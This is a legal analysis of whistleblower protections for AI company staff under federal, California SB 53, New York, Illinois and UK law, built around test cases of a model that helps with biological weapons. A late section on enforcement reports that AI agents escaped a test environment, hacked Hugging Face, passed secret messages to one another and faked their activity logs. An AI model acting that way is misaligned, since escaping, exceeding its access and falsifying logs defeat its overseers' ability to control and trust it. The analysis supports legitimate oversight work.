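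The rules are less strict for disclosures to an inspector general. Since 2024, when people give the intelligence community's inspector general classified information that they had no clearance to see, the disclosure counts as authorised if they otherwise followed the security procedures. This rule overrides any NDA.

### The engineer with a clearance

An engineer with a clearance may learn of a safety risk through ordinary company testing on an unclassified system. A test result does not become classified because a cleared person reads it, so the engineer can use the contractor statutes just as uncleared colleagues can, after checking that no detail overlaps with their classified work.

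Suppose instead that the engineer is adapting the model for an intelligence agency on a classified network, and discovers there that it gives substantial help with biological weapons. The company will release the same model to the public in a month. The contractor statutes no longer apply, because the engineer made the discovery while working for an intelligence agency. A colleague who found the same problem in the commercial version could report it under section 4712 and sue over any retaliation. (California's SB 53 may not help the engineer either, since it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.)

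The urgent-concern procedure fits this case poorly because a private company's public release is not an intelligence activity, however dangerous the model. The engineer could instead complain about the agency's conduct, for example that it relies on a model it knows to be unsafe, or has learned of a grave danger and warned nobody. An inspector general might accept that as a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity. The committees would then hear about the model, although the complaint would formally be about the agency.

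A disclosure under section 3234 looks more promising, because the engineer needs only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. They could take the result through secure channels to a supervisor, an inspector general or a member of an intelligence committee. If the company or the agency retaliated, the engineer's protection would depend on whether the executive branch enforced the law.

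The inspector general for the intelligence community has access to agency records and to contractors' employees, and nobody can refuse the office a document merely because it is classified. But the Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, and must explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The inspector general could recommend that the agency stop using the model but could not delay the commercial release.

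The office also might not understand the test result. The law requires an inspector general to have experience in intelligence or national security and ability in a field such as accounting, law or investigations, but it does not list a scientific or technical background. The office can hire outside experts, but a month would leave them little time to examine a frontier model.

### If the government builds the AI itself

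These limits would affect many more people if the government took over frontier AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a project under direct federal control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive ability. A commission that advises Congress on China called for such a programme in 2024. Researchers who now work for private companies would become government employees or contractors, and much of their work would probably become classified. Their rights would depend heavily on which agency ran the project. Contractors' staff could go to court over retaliation if it was an ordinary civilian department, but not if it was an intelligence agency.

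Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a formal channel for technical staff who disagree with a safety decision. Several agencies already have one, but some only make sure that leaders hear the objection. She prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel reviews the disagreement. Ideally the members have technical expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. A representative can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Such a panel would supply the expertise that an inspector general's office may lack. However, the federal Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether whistleblower law protects people who use these channels. She therefore wants Congress to amend the law to protect both employees and contractors who use them.

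Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. Extending the pause would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the final decision left to a civilian-led board of technical experts whose authority would come from Congress. She models the rule on the cord that any Toyota production-line worker can pull to stop the line. She acknowledges that someone might abuse this power to sabotage the project, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause and receive a quick review. Either version would give a worker's warning more immediate effect than any existing federal channel does. But the leaders of a secret project racing a foreign rival might not accept such a rule or respect it under pressure.

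## California: the general whistleblower law and SB 53

The federal contractor statutes help an AI worker only if the employer does business with the government. Two California statutes have no such condition. The older one, the general whistleblower law, protects every employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a smaller group of employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It also gives AI developers new legal duties, so more of what they do can count as a violation.

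### The general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The employee can report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes two more rules that are useful to safety testers: the protection applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, and an employer may not punish someone merely because it believes they "may disclose information".

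This fills several gaps in federal law, such as the lack of job protection for someone who reports an export violation. But Section 1102.5 keeps the violation requirement, so it does not protect the tester in the test case, whose employer has broken no rule.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computational operations. A frontier developer is "large" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

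SB 53's whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, apply to frontier developers of any size. They protect a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the employee does not suspect a violation. The quoted phrase is close to the federal danger standard, so courts may well use federal cases to decide what makes a danger specific. But SB 53 is much narrower than the federal standard because it requires a catastrophic risk.

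A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to either of two harms. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
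- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from the following:

- information that the model gives out, if a source other than an AI model of this kind already makes it public in substantially similar form
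- lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that the model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it

Small changes to the facts can move a danger across the line.

| Danger | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill thousands | Yes | Listed cause, well above the threshold |
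| It gives expert-level help with a nerve agent that could kill 20 people and seriously injure 60 in one attack | Yes | Serious injuries count as well as deaths |
| It gives the same help, but an attack could harm at most 40 people | No | Below the threshold |
| It shuts down hospital networks on its own, and 100 patients could die | Yes | Cyberattack without human oversight |
| A criminal directs the same attack step by step | Probably not | A human supervises the cyberattack |
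| A chatbot encourages self-harm, and 200 users could die over several years | No | No single incident and no listed cause |
| A safety failure could wipe $5 billion off the developer's share price | No | Lost equity value does not count as property damage |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and raises the concern that it will deter people, because few employees can calculate how much harm a new kind of risk might do. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. The threshold is also easy to meet for a pathogen that spreads from person to person. It is a bigger obstacle for chemical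 weapons and cyberattacks, where a company could plausibly argue that the likely death toll is 30 rather than 60.

The exclusion for federal activity is harder to defend. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the government's atomic tests in Nevada were lawful but greatly harmed people's health.

### Who counts as a covered employee

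Only a covered employee can use the danger rule. SB 53 defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
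- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (this does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour)

LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that courts could read the term broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security, as responsible for the risk that someone steals the weights. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

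Under SB 53, covered employees may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition can lie in the future. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, but it seems to have confused catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents. Three of the four types of critical safety incident require actual harm, but for whistleblowers that list only determines which employees are covered, based on their jobs.

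### How safety promises become legal duties

Before SB 53, a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law. Now a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaching the framework violates state law. Any employee in California can report that violation under section 1102.5, whether or not they work on safety, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. Because the report concerns a violation of law, the federal trade secret immunity can also apply.

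SB 53 imposes these main duties:

- **Framework.** A large developer must describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from its own use of its models.
- **Release reports.** Every frontier developer must publish basic information with each new model. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
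- **Internal use.** A large developer must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- **Incidents.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- **Honesty.** A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not do so about its compliance with its framework. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

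The engineer who found that dozens of contractors could copy a dangerous model's weights with one shared password had no violation to report under export law. Under SB 53, if the company promised in its framework to strictly limit access to unreleased weights, the shared password breaks that promise, and the engineer can report it to any government agency. A covered employee might be able to report the shared password without such a promise, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the way a company stores a model.

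The rule on false statements is also more useful to a safety worker than its equivalent in securities law, because nobody has to show that the statement would matter to an investor.

The obvious weakness of SB 53 is that companies write their own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, as saying that the law asks companies to "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments.

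### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a danger to the attorney general, to a "federal authority", to a manager with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The last category may not include a company lawyer or human resources officer who has no responsibility for safety incidents.

Luskin notes that SB 53 does not specify whether "attorney general" means the state or the US attorney general. It seems clearly to mean the state attorney general, since the act requires the attorney general to report each year to California's legislature, and the US attorney general would count as a federal authority anyway. It is less clear whether a member of Congress would count as a federal authority. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

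Employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. It offers some confidentiality, although LawAI criticises the outside channels for not guaranteeing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. Reports from covered employees are also exempt from California's public records law.

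A large frontier developer must give covered employees an internal way to report anonymously. It must update anyone who reports every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. This makes it harder for a manager to keep a warning from the board.

However, the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, while an employee may use this channel with only a good-faith belief. LawAI points out that a company could probably work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people have access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. If the company then punished an employee who was sincere but had weak evidence, the employee might have no claim under SB 53.

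The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a separate portal for confidential reports of critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal as open to both developers and the public. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not include the office among the permitted recipients of a covered employee's report of danger, but any employee can report a violation to it because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

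An employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure protected by SB 53 can sue, with the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. When deciding this, it must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. The court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. SB 53 bars any contract, including an NDA, from preventing a protected disclosure.

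SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects this omission to cause litigation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nevertheless tells employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* that workers may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. The act also does not mention vested equity. A worker could argue that a contract that cancels equity after a report "prevents" the disclosure, but a company might reply that the contract only makes disclosure expensive.

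### The test case in San Francisco

The safety tester is almost certainly a covered employee, because the job is to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A biological attack could easily harm more than 50 people in a single incident, and the law lists help with biological weapons as a cause. The tester does not need to find that a rule was broken.

The company could reasonably object that "substantial" help falls short of the "expert-level" help the definition requires, and that everything the model wrote is already in published papers. The tester's best answer to the second objection is that the exclusion covers public information, while the danger may come from the model's ability to diagnose a novice's mistakes and suggest what to try next. A trial in which novices with the model did far better than novices with a search engine would be strong evidence against both objections.

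If the tester has such evidence, they can take it to the attorney general, and the company may not fire them for it. The company could still sue them for disclosing trade secrets, however. The federal trade secret immunity would not cover the report, because the tester suspects no violation. Such a lawsuit would look very much like retaliation, but it is unsettled whether SB 53 would defeat a federal trade secret claim.

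SB 53 lets the attorney general pass the tester's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene where nobody has broken a law, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks, so the release could go ahead on schedule.

However, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including their results, by the day it releases the model. The company could have stayed silent about the tester's finding under the main securities antifraud rule, but a summary that left it out would probably violate SB 53 if the finding came from an assessment under the company's framework. The company may still redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. The tester could report the omission, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million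 for each violation, but SB 53 gives no power to withdraw the model.

Suppose instead that an engineer who builds the payment system reads about the result on an internal message board. The engineer is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, and section 1102.5 does not apply because the company has broken no rule. If the engineer writes to the attorney general and the company fires them, the best remaining claim is probably wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which employees not covered by SB 53 can bring, but its outcome would still be hard to predict. It would be safer to ask a colleague on the safety team to make the report.

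But if the company promised in its framework not to release a model with this result until certain safeguards were in place, and then released it without them, the engineer can report a violation even without knowing any biology.

A contractor who does the same work as the tester has the least protection. SB 53's danger rule covers only employees, and so does section 1102.5. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Someone employed by an outside testing firm could report a violation under section 1102.5, which does not require the violation to be their own employer's. For a report of danger, they would have to show that the developer was also their employer. Greenberg Traurig considers California's rules on joint employers broad enough that developers should have their contractors adopt compliant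 practices. (The contractor in New York would look to that state's law instead.)

### The case for a narrow law

State Senator Scott Wiener's drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, advisers and board members until the bill's last month in the legislature. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited protection to employees responsible for safety incidents. The committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among several changes that responded to opponents' concerns. Other changes reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

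Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more people might use them unfairly against companies, and that he took seriously the developers' wish to protect their trade secrets. LawAI criticizes the limits but sees one advantage in them, which is that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

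The trade secret argument is a good reason to restrict who receives a report, which SB 53 already does by leaving out the press and keeping the reports out of public records. It is a weaker reason to restrict who may report, since a payment engineer's confidential letter to the attorney general would expose no more than a safety tester's. The argument about informed reports is a stronger reason for that restriction, because too many poorly informed warnings could overwhelm a small state office. But it is also a reason to include contractors, since developers often hire them to test models for dangerous capabilities.

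The state's fines for retaliation are also small, at up to $10,000 per violation, and LawAI considers them no deterrent to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee's own lawsuit is a greater threat, particularly because a judge can intervene early.

### Enforcement and use by December 2026

It is hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. These counts may have been too low even then. CalMatters (2025) named Google alongside OpenAI, and Kodama and Chen also included Anthropic. xAI probably counts as large too, since its affiliates include the social network X. After another year of larger training runs, all four companies very likely meet both thresholds, but SB 53 creates no public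 register to confirm this.

The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in its framework. The group alleged that the framework required additional safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that its tests showed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

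An OpenAI employee who agreed with the Midas Project's reading would have had a good claim to protection, even if that reading was wrong. The employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its framework, and the company's admission of ambiguity would help show that the belief was reasonable.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person had told them to do this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

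*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why OpenAI might have no duty to report. The attack caused no deaths, injuries or massive damage, so it could qualify only as an incident in which a model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena mainly doubted that it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the deception much clearer, though OpenAI could still dispute the increase in catastrophic risk. An employee who believed that OpenAI should have filed a report would have a reasonable case for protection even if the state's view is correct.

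A complaint based on the framework may be simpler. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading, the models had reached "critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about this. According to Fortune, OpenAI announced in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. If the framework required such controls, an engineer who saw the work continue without them would have a violation to report, even if the model had not been released and the public had not been harmed.

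Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he may have more power over OpenAI than SB 53 alone gives him. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, notes that Bonta signed a binding agreement with the company when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether the industry complies with state consumer protection, data security and privacy laws. A tester's report could therefore help an existing investigation even if it reveals no violation of SB 53.

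*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement the law, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

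By early December 2026, the attorney general had announced no penalties under SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell how many employees have used its whistleblower rules, because the reports are confidential. The attorney general must begin publishing anonymised annual figures in January 2027.

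## Laws that protect reports of danger in New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom have general employment laws that protect reports of danger in any industry. They weren't written for AI, but they cover more workers than SB 53, whose danger rule protects only safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Under these laws, a worker doesn't have to show that more than 50 people could be hurt.

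### New York's section 740

The old text of section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which Justia reproduces, mainly protected employees who reported an actual violation of law that also created a "substantial and specific danger."

The legislature rewrote the section in 2021, and the changes took effect on January 26, 2022, according to a state appeals court in *Clendenin v VOA of Am.—Greater N.Y. Inc* (New York Courts). The current text (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects an employee who reports an activity, policy or practice of the employer that they reasonably believe violates a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", so a report of such a danger is now protected even if no law was broken.

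A hotel worker complained that windows without safety bars stood wide open and that flammable materials blocked a fire exit, and the hotel later dismissed him. According to New York Appellate Digest, the appeals court found that his claim would have failed under the old law because he couldn't prove an actual violation. The court applied the new test retroactively and revived the claim. Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024) appears to describe the same ruling.

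The section covers former employees. It also covers independent contractors who are "natural persons", carry out work that furthers the employer's business, and are not employers themselves. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the worker's job. Workers are also protected if they threaten to disclose a dangerous activity, object to it, or refuse to take part in it. A tester could therefore decline to sign off on a model without first meeting the railroad law's requirement to show that death was imminent.

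Workers may report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which the section defines to include any member or employee of Congress or a state legislature, any court, any police force, and any federal, state or local agency. A tester could therefore report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, though most of its scientists would not qualify as recipients under the federal contractor statutes. The definition leaves out journalists, safety organisations and foreign governments.

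Before going to a public body, the worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The section waives this duty in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or the destruction of evidence.
- The activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
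- The worker reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone.
- The worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The last exception fits the test case almost exactly, since the managers know about the result and plan to release the model anyway. It is also safer to rely on than the exception for imminent danger, which has no reasonable-belief wording, so a court might ask whether the danger really was imminent.

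A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost wages, "benefits and other remuneration", legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. A worker has a good argument that "other remuneration" includes lost equity, but Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, would prefer a law that mentions equity explicitly. They cite self-reported data in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

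Ganz and Koch recommend New York's danger rule as the model for AI legislation, but other parts of section 740 fall short of their recommendations. They want workers to have at least three years to sue. They also want only employees to be able to recover legal fees, but a New York court can order an employee to pay the employer's fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact. Section 740 also doesn't ban contracts that prevent protected disclosures, as SB 53 does. A company that sued a tester for breaching an NDA would arguably be "penalizing" them for the report, but the tester would have to win that argument in court, and the federal trade secret immunity would not help.

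### The attorney general's portal and the RAISE Act

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that the appeal was open to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a company.

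The attorney general is a public body, so section 740 protects a report of danger to her portal. But her office may not be able to act on a report of danger alone, because the powers mentioned in the alert depend on violations, such as weak data security under the state's SHIELD Act or hacking under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a worker reports anonymously and their employer guesses who sent the report, the worker will have to prove that they made it to claim protection, so keeping a copy would help.

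From January 1, 2027, James will also enforce the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's law on frontier models. It largely copies SB 53's definitions and duties, but where the two laws differ, New York's is mostly stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

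The state must also publish a list of the large developers that register, which will give workers information that California's law does not provide. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened.

The RAISE Act no longer has whistleblower clauses. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general, but amendments signed in March 2026 removed the whole section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Section 740 already covers most of these people, so the removal matters less than it seems to. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly leaves rights under other laws intact,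 so any worker covered by section 740 can report a breach of the act as a violation of law.

The same amendments removed a rule that would have been more useful to the tester, which barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The release in the test case might well have broken that rule, which would have given the tester a violation to report and the attorney general a reason to go to court before anyone was hurt. Now the release is lawful as long as the company follows its framework and publishes an honest summary.

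Section 740 may outlast the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Section 740 is a much less obvious target because it is a general employment law that never mentions AI.

### The contractor in New York

Earlier laws treated self-employed testers worse than those employed by an outside testing firm, but section 740 treats them better. One example would be a freelancer in Brooklyn who evaluates models for a developer based in San Francisco.

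The freelancer is a natural person whose work furthers the developer's business, so the developer counts as their employer. That would change if the freelancer hired an assistant, and it might change if they contracted through their own company, since a company is not a natural person. The freelancer reasonably believes that releasing the model would endanger the public and can show that the managers know this and will not change course, so the freelancer can send the results straight to the attorney general. If the developer then cancels the contract, the freelancer can sue for lost income.

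A tester employed by an outside firm has a harder case, because section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". The tester's employer is the firm, but the developer releases the model. The tester could argue that the two companies employ them jointly, or that the firm's own practice of approving such models is dangerous. Either argument might succeed, but a testing firm that fired someone to keep an important client would have a plausible defence.

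The developer might also cite a clause in the freelancer's contract that applies California law, which protects contractors much less. A New York court might refuse to let a contract remove a right that the legislature gave to people working in the state, but the freelancer should have a lawyer read the clause before reporting.

### Illinois

Since amendments took effect on January 1, 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected an employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as quoted by LawAI. Unlike New York's wording, the Illinois wording expressly includes danger to the company's own staff.

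Good faith is, at least in theory, a lower standard than reasonable belief. If Illinois courts interpret it the way federal courts have interpreted the railroad law, a tester who sincerely misread an experiment would still have protection.

The act covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, and internal reports to a supervisor, an officer or a board member. It does not generally require employees to go to their employer first. It does not cover disclosures to the press. The act also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity, but only if they believe that taking part would break the law. A tester who refused to approve a dangerous model, without believing that approval would be illegal, would therefore be better protected in New York.

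The 2025 amendments also changed who counts as an employee. A company that calls someone a contractor must now show that the person is free from its control, does work that is either outside its usual business or away from its premises, and has an independently established trade. A freelancer who tests models for one developer at that developer's office would probably count as an employee.

Employees in Illinois who win a retaliation suit can get their job back and recover back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, a further $10,000 penalty and their legal costs. The state attorney general can also sue an employer over retaliation.

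The danger wording is too new to have produced much case law, but Illinois judges have considered similar facts under the common law. In Wheeler v. Caterpillar Tractor (1985), a worker said the company had fired him for refusing to operate a machine containing radioactive cobalt. He believed the machine was unsafe and breached federal rules. The Illinois Supreme Court let his claim proceed and compared protecting people from radioactive material to protecting them from violent crime. A tester could argue that protecting people from biological weapons deserves the same treatment, but federal rules already governed radioactive material, and the tester has no rule to cite.

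### The British law

The United Kingdom has protected reports of danger since 1999, when the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 came into force. The act added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has a parallel law. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One of these is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Danger to one person is enough, and the worker doesn't have to allege a violation.

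Parliament added the public-interest test in 2013, mainly to exclude purely personal employment disputes. The test is easy to meet, and a report about a biological attack would easily do so. In Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that an estate agent could reasonably see a public interest even in accounting that allegedly reduced the commission of about 100 managers.

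The disclosure must also contain information, not just an allegation. In a 2010 example from an appeal tribunal, telling hospital managers that they are breaking health and safety rules is only an allegation, whereas telling them that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks conveys information. The Court of Appeal later warned against treating the two as strict opposites, but a tester would still be much safer giving numbers, such as "Novices using the model completed 14 of 20 steps", than writing "this model is dangerous".

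The law covers "workers", a wider group than employees that includes agency staff and many freelancers, but not people who run a genuine business with the company as a client. In Day v Health Education England (2017), a junior doctor raised concerns about staffing in an intensive care unit. The Court of Appeal held that the national training body that had placed him at the hospital could also count as his employer. The rules he relied on could also help a tester whom an outside firm supplies to a developer.

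Conditions become stricter as the worker moves further from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker needs |
|---|---|
| Employer | A qualifying disclosure |
| Lawyer | A qualifying disclosure, made while seeking legal advice |
| Prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a reasonable choice to disclose. The worker must also have told the employer or a prescribed person already, or expect retaliation for doing so, or (if no prescribed person exists) expect the employer to hide the evidence |
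| Anyone else, if the matter is "exceptionally serious" | The same beliefs and motives and a reasonable choice to disclose, but no need to go to the employer first |

Prescribed persons are official recipients that the government has listed, along with the subjects on which each may receive reports. Most are regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for financial services and the Information Commissioner for data protection. Members of the House of Commons are also on the list, but only for subjects that the list assigns to another body.

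At the end of 2025 the list included no regulator for AI in general, nor the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. AISI is probably the British recipient best able to understand the tester's result, but a worker who writes to it must meet the same conditions as one who writes to a newspaper. Ministers could fix this without an act of Parliament, because they can amend the list by order.

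The most promising option on the list is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Its remit includes risks to the public from work activities, such as training and releasing a model. This is much broader than the American rules on workplace safety complaints.

HSE also enforces section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers, as far as is reasonably practicable, not to expose people they don't employ to health or safety risks from their business. In 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London, which had allowed legionella bacteria to grow in its cooling system. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone outside had breathed in the bacteria, because a possible danger was enough. By that reasoning, the release in the test case might not be lawful in Britain. The company would answer that the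 cooling system belonged to the museum, whereas any attack would be a crime freely chosen by a stranger. No reported case applies section 3 to an AI model's capabilities. But the researcher doesn't have to be right about section 3, because the Court of Appeal held in Babula v Waltham Forest College (2007) that a worker's reasonable belief may be wrong about the law as well as the facts.

### The researcher in London

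The researcher should first email a manager the result, the planned release date and an explanation of why the two together endanger people. This email is a protected disclosure, even if writing it is part of the researcher's job. It also meets one of the conditions for reporting outside the company later.

If the managers still plan to release the model, the researcher can then report to HSE and their MP. The researcher must now believe that the information is substantially true. A properly documented test should support that belief. The researcher's expertise can help or hurt their claim to protection. In Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board (2011), an appeal tribunal judged a surgeon's belief by what someone with his medical knowledge could reasonably think, so a specialist who ignores an obvious flaw in the experiment may lose protection that a layperson would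 keep.

The researcher could also report to AISI, because they have already told the employer, they gain nothing personally, and a government body with secure systems is a reasonable recipient for a report about a biological weapons risk. They might not need to tell the manager first, since help with a mass-casualty weapon is among the most serious dangers. Going to a journalist would be riskier because a tribunal would ask why the researcher had not tried a safer recipient, particularly if the story included details that could help an attacker.

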